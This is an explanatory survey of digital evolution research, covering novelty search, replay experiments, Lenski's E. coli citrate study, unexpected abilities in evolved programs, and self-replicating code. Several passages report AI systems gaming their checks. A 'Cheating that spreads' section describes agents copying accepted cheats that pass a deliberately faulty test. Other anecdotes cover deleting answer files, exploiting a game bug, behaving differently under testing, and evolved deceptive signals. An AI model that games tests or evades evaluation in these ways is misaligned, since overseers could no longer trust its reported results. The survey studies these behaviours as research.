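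| Selection method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search took 18,274 trials on average, while rewarding closeness took 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing parents at random.

The researchers designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so it shows that deception can ruin a search but not how common deception is. A reward based on distance along the corridors would have avoided the problem, but writing it requires knowing the way out. Their second experiment is a fairer test because walking is a standard problem in robotics and distance travelled is the standard score. Over 50 runs, simulated two-legged robots evolved by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those rewarded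 for distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best of those rewarded for distance walked 6.8 metres.

A companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), makes a much broader claim, that for most ambitious goals, knowing the goal does not reveal the steps that lead to it. Part of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Users have evolved pictures of cars, faces and butterflies, usually from ancestors that looked nothing like them. When researchers set such pictures as the target, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again.

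The Picbreeder evidence is weaker than it looks. Users succeeded if they found any recognisable picture, whereas the algorithm had to reproduce a particular one, which is harder even if the target is not deceptive.

### Which differences should count?

Novelty search doesn't need a measure of progress, but its designer still has to decide which differences in behaviour count. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position, which also determines success. Kistemaker and Whiteson argue in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011) that this choice brings prior knowledge about the goal back into the search. The designer must know which features of behaviour matter, but not how they matter, so novelty search still requires less knowledge than a carefully shaped reward.

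They tested the effect of this choice on a grid of 100 × 100 squares, where the search had to move a point to the far corner. When only that point's position counted as behaviour, the search needed 63,440 trials on average. When the positions of two irrelevant points also counted, 21 of 70 runs failed within two million trials, and with three, 29 failed.

Ignoring differences between positions can help or hurt. The average fell to 27,427 trials when mirror-image positions with equal prospects of reaching the corner were treated as the same behaviour. But when Kistemaker and Whiteson grouped positions with unequal prospects, only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. They conclude that finding a good description of behaviour may be as hard as solving the original problem.

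Very large behaviour spaces seem to make this worse, because a search could keep exploring differences that don't matter. Lehman and Stanley saw this when they removed two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could wander off and stop somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, though rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

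In another test, Lehman and Stanley put the walls back and recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once, so that 400 numbers described its behaviour. This time, performance did not drop significantly. They suggest that NEAT kept the search from getting lost in pointless variations, because it tries small networks first and these can't produce most such variations.

Kistemaker and Whiteson offer another explanation. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions are strongly correlated with its final one, so recording them adds few new ways for robots to differ. The correlation is weaker in the medium maze, where the search was slower with eight recorded positions than with one. A star-shaped maze did not fit this pattern. Its correlation was only slightly higher than the medium maze's, yet recording just the final position made the search much slower. Kistemaker and Whiteson speculate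 that many robots took different routes into the same narrow corridors and got stuck there, and that their routes affected what their offspring could do.

*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) supports the correlation explanation. It attributes relatively poor results in one task to a much larger behaviour space with uncorrelated features, although novelty search coped with an enlarged space in another. The number of measurements therefore seems to matter less than the number of independent ways a candidate can differ without getting closer to a solution. Few researchers had tested this in large spaces by 2021, when *BR-NS* (2021) reported that most behaviour spaces in the literature had fewer than eight dimensions.

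Most remedies bring back some measure of performance or relevance. Lehman and Stanley later gave a novelty score of zero to any candidate that fell below a minimum standard. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) gave different weights to different features of behaviour. In a resource-sharing task, this made the search spend more time on high-scoring behaviours, but the solutions were not significantly better. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) looks for high performers throughout a deliberately small space of features. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is not better in general than pursuing goals. They suggest using it to find a rough solution and then improving that solution with an ordinary objective.

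Novelty search can get past dead ends, but it can still plateau. Lehman and Stanley concede that a search could keep finding robots that stop at slightly different points in a maze long after one has reached the exit, and that people would find the results underwhelming. Such a search would have plateaued even if it kept producing new behaviour. As with activity statistics, a new kind of ability would count only if it changed the measurements the designer had chosen in advance.

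## What rerunning evolution shows about chance and history

Of the 50 Avida populations rewarded for all nine logic functions, only 23 evolved EQU, although all 50 started with the same program and settings. The successful populations may have had one lucky final mutation, or something much earlier may have made EQU more likely to evolve. An experimenter can find out by restarting a population many times from saved points in its past. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed a similar experiment on a much larger scale, replaying the "tape" of life on Earth to see whether anything like humans would evolve again. Gould thought that nobody could perform it, but researchers have since performed many small versions.

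### Contingency and potentiation

An outcome is *contingent* if it depends on earlier events that did not have to happen. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that Gould never formally defined the word and used it both for chance events and for dependence on earlier events. Researchers test for chance by starting identical populations under identical conditions and seeing how far they diverge. They test for dependence on history by restarting from different points in the past and seeing whether the odds of the outcome change. The two meanings are connected because a random mutation becomes part of the history that affects the odds of later outcomes.

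*Potentiation* is the chance that a given outcome will evolve from a given point in a population's history. A *potentiating event* changes this chance, while the *actualising event* completes the new ability. The actualising event is usually easy to find. In the EQU lineage, it was the mutation at step 111. Potentiating events are harder to identify because they may have no visible effect when they happen.

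### How a replay experiment works

Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Choose a well-defined outcome and a population in which it evolved.
2. Save the state of that population at several points in its history.
3. Restart evolution many times from each point, with the same settings but new random numbers.
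4. Count how many restarts reach the outcome. Their share is the potentiation at that point.
5. Compare the shares over time and look for sudden changes.

Suppose a population solves a problem at generation 400 of a 1,000-generation run. An experimenter replays the run 50 times from generation 300 and 50 times from generation 310. Two of the replays from generation 300 succeed, and 20 of those from generation 310 do, so potentiation rose from 4% to 40%. If those ten generations had made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Chance could easily explain a difference between two successes and four.

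The experimenter can then replay from generation 305, see which half contains the jump, and keep halving the interval until one generation remains. If a program gained two mutations in that generation, ordinary replays can't separate their effects. The experimenter would have to build two programs, each with only one of the mutations, and start replays from each. Ferguson and Lalejini call these *engineered replays*.

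They recommend ending every replay at the same generation as the original run. Replays from generation 310 would then last 690 generations and those from generation 300 would last 700, so extra time could not explain the later group's success. The method is most useful for rare outcomes. If all 50 original populations had solved the problem, success would have been likely from the start and there would be no potentiating event to find.

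### Potential can rise while fitness stays flat

Ferguson and Lalejini demonstrated the method with genetic programming, which evolves programs to solve a given problem. Each program had to label a whole number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. The researchers evolved 1,000 populations of 500 programs for 200 generations, and a program's fitness was the percentage of 100 training cases it got right. In 529 populations, the best program finished at exactly 75%. Only three populations evolved a perfect solution, so the chance of success from a random start was about 0.3%. The researchers replayed these three from every generation up to the solution, 100 times each.

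In one of them, Population A, the best score rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but the chance of eventual success barely changed. At generation 39, that chance jumped from 1% to 40% while the best score stayed at 75%. By generation 57, almost every replay succeeded, although the original population took another 18 generations to find the solution. The best score alone would not have distinguished Population A at generation 39 from the 529 populations that never got past 75%.

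The other two populations behaved differently. In Population B, the chance of success rose from 5% to 62% in the same generation that the best score rose from 75% to 76%. In Population C, the best score climbed past 75% without any increase in the chance of success, which at times fell substantially. The score was at 99% when a change in generation 170 made a perfect solution likely, and one evolved almost immediately.

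These results show that a population can make progress while its score stays flat, and that a rising score can be poor evidence of progress. With only three populations and one simple problem, they can't show how often potential and fitness diverge. The cause of the jump in Population A is still unknown. Its dominant lineage had no mutation in that generation, so the decisive change may have been in which programs reproduced.

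In an Avida experiment, Ferguson and Charles Ofria (2023) studied the evolution of associative learning, the ability to connect a cue with what it predicts. According to Ferguson and Lalejini, replays of one population identified a single mutation that lowered fitness but raised the chance of evolving this ability by 64 percentage points. The ability appeared 26 steps later in the lineage. In the EQU lineage, the harmful mutation came only one step before the new function, so researchers could find it by looking at the parent. Without replays, they would probably have missed one 26 steps back.

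### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best-known replay experiment used living bacteria. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, genetically identical except for a harmless marker in half of them. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples that they can later revive. The populations passed 80,000 generations in 2024.

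The bacteria are meant to feed on a small amount of glucose. The liquid also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't take citrate into the cell when oxygen is present. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the citrate to a recipe from around 1950, whose inventor had found that citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria. Lenski's experiment thus had a large unused food supply from the beginning, though nobody had put it there as food. The researchers had thought a population might evolve the ability to use the citrate, but they made no special effort to bring this about.

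In January 2003, one population, called Ara−3, turned much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused all earlier cases, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. Tests showed that the cells were descendants of the original bacteria and were growing on citrate. Researchers later found weak citrate users in samples from as early as generation 31,500, so the restarted population had already included cells that could use citrate.

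The long delay had two plausible explanations. Citrate use might have needed an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, in which case replays from early and late generations should succeed equally often. Or it might have depended on earlier mutations, in which case replays from later generations should succeed more often.

In replays reported in 2008, Blount, Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from single clones taken at different times. Citrate use evolved again 19 times, always from clones taken at generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. In later clones, the ability arose on the order of once per trillion cell divisions. At that rate, the ancestral cells alone should have produced about eight citrate users, and the chance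 of finding none would have been well below 1%. This is strong evidence that the population's history had raised the odds of evolving citrate use, though they remained very low.

Blount and others then sequenced 29 clones and found that the actualising mutation had duplicated a stretch of DNA. This put a copy of a silent citrate-transporter gene under the control of a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The cells could use citrate only weakly at first, and further copies of the duplicated stretch strengthened the ability. The distribution of clones that could evolve the ability suggested at least two potentiating mutations.

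*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* describes a mutation that helped cells grow on another food, acetate, and helped the first weak citrate users avoid extinction. Potentiation can therefore work by making a mutation more frequent or by helping its first carriers survive. Populations can also lose their potential to innovate, and Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the evolution of citrate use depended on keeping that potential until competition had subsided.

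### Was citrate use really so unlikely?

Some microbiologists reject the usual interpretation of these results. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, cite a study in which they and their colleagues evolved citrate use far more quickly. Their bacteria went without fresh glucose for much longer, and 46 independent citrate-using mutants arose within 12 to 100 generations. Other critics add that the daily routine in Lenski's experiment gives citrate users less than a day to benefit before more glucose arrives, so weak early versions have little chance to spread. Lenski replied that the disagreement was about interpretation, not data, and that citrate use in the original experiment still depended on mutations that had accumulated earlier.

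The two sets of results are compatible. Blount's replays show that history mattered under Lenski's conditions, and the faster experiments show that different conditions make the same ability much easier to evolve. An estimate of potentiation therefore applies to a population in a particular environment and doesn't measure how hard an ability is to evolve in general.

### A predictable trend in fitness

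The bacteria's average fitness followed a much more regular course than the evolution of citrate use. In 2013, Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of data, of the same two types that Wiser later applied to Avida. Here w is average fitness, measured as growth rate relative to the ancestor's in direct competition, and t is the number of generations:

- w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431), which approaches a ceiling of about 1.70.
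- w = (0.00515t + 1)<sup>0.0950</sup>, a *power law*, which slows down but has no ceiling.

The power law gives a fitness of 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.55 after 20,000 and 1.72 after 60,000. It would not reach 2 until about generation 286,000, roughly 118 years after the experiment began, so growth without a ceiling can still be extremely slow. The power law and the curve with a ceiling both fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. When Wiser and colleagues fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted the later data, while the curve with a ceiling consistently predicted too little improvement.

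Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested the curves on new data. They ran more than 1,100 contests between a common competitor and bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The table compares the predicted and observed increases in average fitness:

| Generations | Curve with a ceiling | Power law | Observed |
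|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The power law predicted slightly too little improvement, but it came much closer than the other curve. In Avida, by contrast, the curve with a ceiling fitted best, and several populations later exceeded that ceiling. Lenski and colleagues describe a model in which the power law arises because beneficial mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and because lineages with different beneficial mutations compete with one another.

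### Predicting the average but not the innovation

A forecaster with only the first 20,000 generations of data could have predicted average fitness at generation 50,000 quite accurately, but would have seen no sign in those figures that one population would start growing on citrate. Because only one of the twelve populations did so, the chance of success is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 38%.

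The 2015 test of the fitness forecast covered only nine of the twelve populations, because the standard contests don't work for citrate users or for bacteria that no longer form countable colonies. It therefore left out Ara−3, the population with the most dramatic innovation. The forecast succeeded for populations that mostly kept getting better at living on glucose, so the test doesn't show whether a fitness curve stays reliable after a population gains a new way of living.

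The contrast extends beyond citrate. Blount and colleagues reviewed many experiments with replicate populations, which tended to be most alike in overall fitness, less alike in the traits that produced it, and less alike still in their genes. Populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved often performed quite differently in other environments. A forecast of an overall score can therefore be right even if the abilities behind it are hard to predict.

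Replays suggest that a later extinction in Ara−3 owed more to chance. A minority of bacteria that could not use citrate survived alongside the citrate users for thousands of generations, then died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. Turner, Blount and Lenski restarted the population 20 times from a sample taken 500 generations before the extinction. The minority survived the next 500 generations in all 20 replays, which suggests that the chance of extinction in that period was below about 14%. The researchers attributed the extinction to a rare disturbance in the environment. It might not have been predictable even from a complete record of the population's genes at the starting point.

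### Some founders evolve more easily than others

History can matter from the first organism. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) evolved ten populations from each founder to separate the founder's influence from later luck, which Fortuna and colleagues' experiment could not do. They found their founders by searching a billion random programs of 15 instructions, rather than designing them by hand. Seventy-five of the programs could reproduce, though 53 of these made systematic copying errors at first.

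All but one of the 75 belonged to one of two types, which the researchers named "hc" and "fg" after pairs of instructions in the programs' code. To copy itself, an Avida program needs one pointer that reads the original and another, 15 places further on, that writes the copy. An hc program moves the writing pointer there directly. An fg program runs its copying loop about 15 extra times to move both pointers, then moves the reading pointer back. With a five-instruction loop that copies one instruction per pass, an hc program needs 85 steps to reproduce and an fg program needs 160.

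LaBar and colleagues first let the populations evolve for 1,000 generations with no rewards except those that come from copying faster. The populations that became fittest all descended from hc founders. The researchers then started again from the original founders, rewarded the nine logic functions and ran the populations for 10,000 generations. In a third experiment, they rewarded the same functions but started from the fittest descendants of the populations that had evolved for speed. They counted the founders that gained a logic function in at least one of their ten populations:

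| Type | Founders | Gained a function from the original founder | Gained a function after evolving for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| hc | 62 | 26 | 7 |
| fg | 12 | 10 | 10 |

LaBar and colleagues attribute the difference to how the genomes fill up. The hc programs can easily improve by adding copying instructions, but these take up positions that might otherwise have evolved into something new. The fg programs have fewer ways to copy faster, so more of their code stays free to change. Early gains in fitness can therefore reduce the chance of new abilities. This agrees with the genetic programming result that fitness and potential can change independently, and gives a reason why potential might fall as fitness rises.

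The founder also mattered when researchers tested every possible short program instead of a sample. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion possible Avida programs of eight instructions and found 914 that could reproduce, which also fell into the hc and fg types. They evolved ten populations from each of these programs, allowing genomes to grow, and only fg founders gained logic functions. The fg founders also gained more fitness, so the experiment shows no trade-off between improving and innovating. However, it was not a clean test for a trade-off, because performing logic functions also raised fitness. In both studies, fg founders were better at gaining new functions, but the trade-off may depend on a fixed genome length.

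### What replays can't do

Replays require a lot of computation. Ferguson and Lalejini needed about 37,000 of them to study three successful populations, compared with 1,000 runs in the original experiment. Testing fewer starting points requires less computation but can miss a brief rise and fall in potential. A search also can't use replays to decide which programs to keep during a run, because measuring a population's potential would take longer than finishing the run.

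Another problem is that researchers often save a small sample or a single genome instead of a whole population, which Ferguson and Lalejini report can systematically bias the results. A sample may leave out rivals or partners that affected what evolved. Blount's replays started from single clones, although at least three lineages had coexisted in Ara−3 for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared. The replays are therefore good evidence about the clones' genetic potential but weaker evidence about the whole population's.

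Even when researchers fix the outcome in advance, as Ferguson and Lalejini did, they have to pick a population that has already reached it. If the outcome was rare to begin with, that population's chance of reaching it must have risen to near certainty at some point, so only the timing and causes of the rise are informative. It is also unknown whether the events that made success likely in one population would do the same in another.

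Replays can give little warning of an ability that nobody has yet observed. If 100 replays from each of ten starting points all fail to produce it, the measured potential is zero at every starting point, whether the ability is impossible or just too rare to appear in 1,000 attempts. And if nobody tests for the ability, some replays may produce it unnoticed.

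## Abilities nobody asked for

Most of what researchers know about unforeseen outcomes comes from anecdotes, which circulated by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published 32 of them. The anecdotes mix four kinds of surprise:

- *Unforeseen method*: programs reach the rewarded goal in a way the designers had not imagined.
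- *Exploited flaw*: programs score highly because of a mistake in the scoring or the simulator, without doing what the designers wanted.
- *Unrewarded trait*: something evolves that earns no reward from the experimenters.
- *Overlooked consequence*: the outcome follows so directly from the rules that the designers could have worked it out beforehand.

Seven cases from the collection show the differences:

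| Experiment | Reward | What evolved | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged robot | Speed, judged separately for each pattern of foot contact | Walking on its elbows with all six feet in the air | Unforeseen method |
| Avida programs on a food trail | Steps on the trail, minus steps off it | Counting steps | Unforeseen method |
| The Atari game Q*bert | Points | Moves that trigger a bug and earn a huge number of points | Exploited flaw |
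| Automatic program repair | Output that matches answers stored in files | Deleting the answer files, which gave every program a perfect score | Exploited flaw |
| Avida programs with 50 instructions | Nothing for copying a genome twice | Genomes of about double the length | Unrewarded trait |
| Simulated jumping creatures | Height of the centre of gravity | Tall towers that never move | Overlooked consequence |
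| Lens design | Performance under a written specification | A lens more than 20 metres thick | Overlooked consequence |

The doubled genomes came from an accident in the copying loop. An Avida program normally checks after each copied instruction whether it has reached the end of its genome. In some programs, a mutation added a second copy instruction to the loop, which then copied two instructions between checks. A program like this with 51 instructions copies the 51st and then the first again before it checks, so it misses the end and goes through the genome a second time. Twice 51 is even, so the second pass ends exactly at a check, and the offspring has 102 instructions. Parasitism in Tierra was also an unrewarded trait, though natural selection favoured it.

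It can be hard to tell an exploited flaw from an overlooked consequence, and the jumping experiment produced both. The towers were predictable without a simulation, because a tall body has a high centre of gravity. The experimenter then rewarded the distance between the ground and whichever block had started lowest. Creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. This improved their scores almost tenfold without a jump and was much harder to foresee. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes surprises look more predictable than they were, so a fair test is whether someone could have derived the outcome from the written rules before the run. Programs have also evolved to behave differently in tests than elsewhere, which exploits a flaw in the test.

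### Which surprises are new abilities?

The Q*bert exploit is too unreliable to count as a capability. Lehman and colleagues report that it raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. But *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which describes the original experiment, reports that three long training runs with the same settings produced networks that averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. Even the best network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions, and almost all of its average came from the other eight.

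The elbow-walking robot is a better example of an ability nobody asked for. Its designers wanted a large stock of gaits, so that a damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked. They varied how long each foot touched the ground and searched for the fastest gait for every combination. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) reports a final map of about 13,000 gaits. The team had expected the place for a gait with no foot contact to stay empty, so they noticed when the search filled it with a robot walking on its elbows. They might have missed an equally odd gait elsewhere in the map.

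The step counter is the best candidate for an unplanned capability. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) studied how digital organisms evolve to use memory. Each program walked along one of four trails and could sense only the square it stood on. Every new square of trail doubled its bonus, and every step off the trail cancelled one doubling. Programs could not sense the end of the trail in advance, so the researchers thought the best strategy was to take one step too far and then stop. In one population, a program did better on trails that turned right by counting its steps and turning back at a set distance, so it never left the trail. The researchers did not explicitly reward counting, and its appearance was a complete surprise.

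But the new ability was narrow. The same program still stepped off the end of left-turning trails. It turned back too early when the researchers lengthened a right-turning trail, and it failed to reproduce on a longer, unfamiliar one. Lehman and colleagues report the perfect score but not these failures, so such anecdotes are worth checking against the original papers.

Other unforeseen methods would be more worrying in an AI system. In one set of experiments, robots with blue lights earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison. Some learned to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to light up beside the poison, although nobody had explicitly rewarded deceptive signals.

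### Surprises without a denominator

The anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues are good evidence that surprises happen in many kinds of digital evolution, including robots, games and program repair, but they can't show how often. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common rather than exceptional. However, they asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as expected, and 90 surprises would be 9% of 1,000 experiments but only 0.09% of 100,000. The true number of surprises is probably higher than 90, because researchers usually fix a bug and publish only the final, successful experiment.

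Grabowski and colleagues report that step counting evolved in 1 of 50 populations. That is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 11%. This rate covers only one ability, which the researchers singled out after it appeared. The other 49 populations may have evolved unexpected abilities that nobody looked for.

How often surprises occur also depends on who is making the predictions. Lehman and colleagues observe that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still see comical results in new simulations. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. A more reliable method would be for experimenters to write down their expectations before each run and for someone else to compare these with a random sample of the results.

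### Self-replicators from random code

Most experiments with digital organisms start from a program that can already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random code and no fitness function. They filled a "soup" with random strings of 64 bytes and treated each string as a program in BFF, a very small language in which programs can rewrite themselves. The system then repeated three steps:

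1. Pick two programs at random and join them into one program of 128 bytes.
2. Run it, up to a maximum number of steps.
3. Cut the result in half and return both halves to the soup.

The system has no command for reproduction. But if a program happens to copy its own bytes over its partner's, the soup then contains two copies, and their number can grow. Replicators emerged in 40% of 1,000 runs. In a control with 1,000 short runs, they emerged in only three, so they rarely came straight from the random starting code. With random mutation switched off, they still emerged in about half the runs, because programs also create variation by rewriting one another. They have not emerged in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although self-copying programs are possible in it.

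Nothing here rewarded self-replication, but it was not entirely unexpected, since the researchers were looking for it. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza had already found self-copying Lisp programs by random search.

Some of the same researchers later found a simpler explanation for the result. The 2024 experiment detected replicators only once they had taken over the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests individual programs, so they could measure how long the first replicator took to appear. They compared the soup with simply generating random strings:

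| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with a 50% chance that each byte is an instruction | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions one program length apart. With a sensible mix of bytes, random sampling found replicators far sooner than the soup did. The comparison slightly favors random sampling, because people chose the mix. When Knierim and colleagues made all byte values equally likely and mutated each byte with a probability of 1%, roughly the rate at which the soup changed itself, they had to test 440 million programs to find a replicator. Replicators also still needed interaction to spread. When the researchers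 blocked interactions that joined separately copied pieces of code, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

These results suggest that the first appearance of replicators was partly a consequence that researchers had overlooked. About one random string in 29 million can copy itself, so a researcher with a suitable detector could have estimated the odds before running the soup. Avida's users also misjudged the odds. C G and colleagues explain that experimenters wrote Avida's ancestors by hand because they assumed that chance would never produce a self-replicator. The assumption is reasonable for a particular program of 15 instructions, since 1,000 processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find it. But the exhaustive search described earlier found 914 replicators with only eight instructions, and a further search found none with seven.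 Researchers can therefore use sampling to anticipate an ability, as long as they know what to test for.

The language also makes self-replication easier. As in Tierra, the system supplies the machinery that runs the code, so a program only has to copy itself.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a reward for calculating polynomials. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in machine code for the Z80 microprocessor, and divided them among 32 niches, each with its own polynomial. A program that gave the right answer for three test inputs became more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself without help. Both self-copying and the ability to calculate polynomials evolved.

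Programs were rewarded only for calculation, but the reward also affected how they copied themselves. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later replicators used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying. This left room for the calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose. These compact replicators also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copy instruction and similar instructions, programs evolved a copying loop from another instruction. Without tasks, that loop had not fully replaced the early replicators after ten million rounds. A developer who knows exactly what a system rewards may therefore still fail to predict how the reward will change its other abilities. The system also had a ceiling,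 which Cicala and colleagues attribute partly to the 32-byte limit.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Researchers can measure how often a behaviour occurs if they define it before the experiment. Vaid did this for *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid preregistered 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

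Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer that the test required. In many experiments, they could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

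| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat, in live teams | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| One accepted cheat planted in the record | 96% | 44% with none |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% | None |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, same conversation | 70% | 32% with an empty record earlier |
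| Only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | 32% with notes from an agent that had seen an empty record |
| A neighbour's cheat, in networks of 256 agents | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbour |

The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. In the live teams, the first cheat and the later ones could both have happened because the problem was easy to cheat on. When Vaid planted the cheat, the rate still rose from 44% to 96%. The 44% also depended on how the instructions described acceptance. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the instructions didn't include that sentence.

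In the network experiment, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The rates therefore apply to particular models and problems, and every problem was a programming task with one faulty test.

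Vaid could measure these rates because the test was deliberately faulty and cheating was defined beforehand. For the same reason, the cheating was an expected use of a known flaw, not an unplanned capability. The study shows how often a known behaviour occurred, but it doesn't show how many unknown behaviours to expect.

The spread of cheating partly resembles selection in a population. Agents produced variation, since every cheat in the first experiment was original code. Later agents could adopt approaches from the record, which is a loose form of inheritance. Success affected what spread, since agents were much more likely to copy a cheat labeled "accepted" than an identical one without that label.

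In Vaid's experiments, no agent reproduced or died, and the models' weights never changed. Cheating became common because agents that read about it changed their behaviour. This is closer to imitation than to selection in Avida, where a trait becomes common because its carriers leave more offspring. Rejected cheats, which selection would have removed, stayed in the record, and many agents copied them. Inheritance was also weak, since most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent received only written notes. Accepted cheats might persist for longer if they entered a shared memory or the training data for later models. Vaid calls it an important open problem whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

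## Rivals and generated tasks as sources of new abilities

If evolution in a computer stops producing new abilities because its environment runs out of challenges, a supply of new challenges should keep it going. Researchers have tried to provide new challenges either by letting agents compete with rivals that keep improving or by building a generator that invents new tasks as agents solve the old ones.

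### How arms races stall

In *coevolution*, competing or interacting populations change the conditions each other must meet, as hosts and parasites did in Tierra. This could in principle continue forever, but arms races often stall in one of these ways:

- *Cycling*: a population that plays rock gives way to one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every change is an improvement against the current opponent, yet after three changes nobody has learned anything new.
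- *Disengagement*: one side gets so far ahead that its opponents always lose. A slightly better loser then scores no higher than the worst one, so selection can't tell them apart.
- *Mediocre stable states*: both sides settle for behaviour that works well enough against each other. Two chess programs that always repeat moves until the game is drawn may never learn to play the rest of it.

Scores in the contest itself don't reveal these failures, just as a steady 50% success rate on self-generated tasks doesn't show whether a solver is improving. Researchers have to examine the players' behavior or test them against outside opponents.

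### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

The best-known arms race between AI agents is the game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

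Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96, so the hiders had time to prepare. At every later step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. Agents earned no points for using the boxes or ramps. This arms race involved no births or deaths, because the agents improved through reinforcement learning.

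| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
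| Hiders lock every box before they build | Later still |

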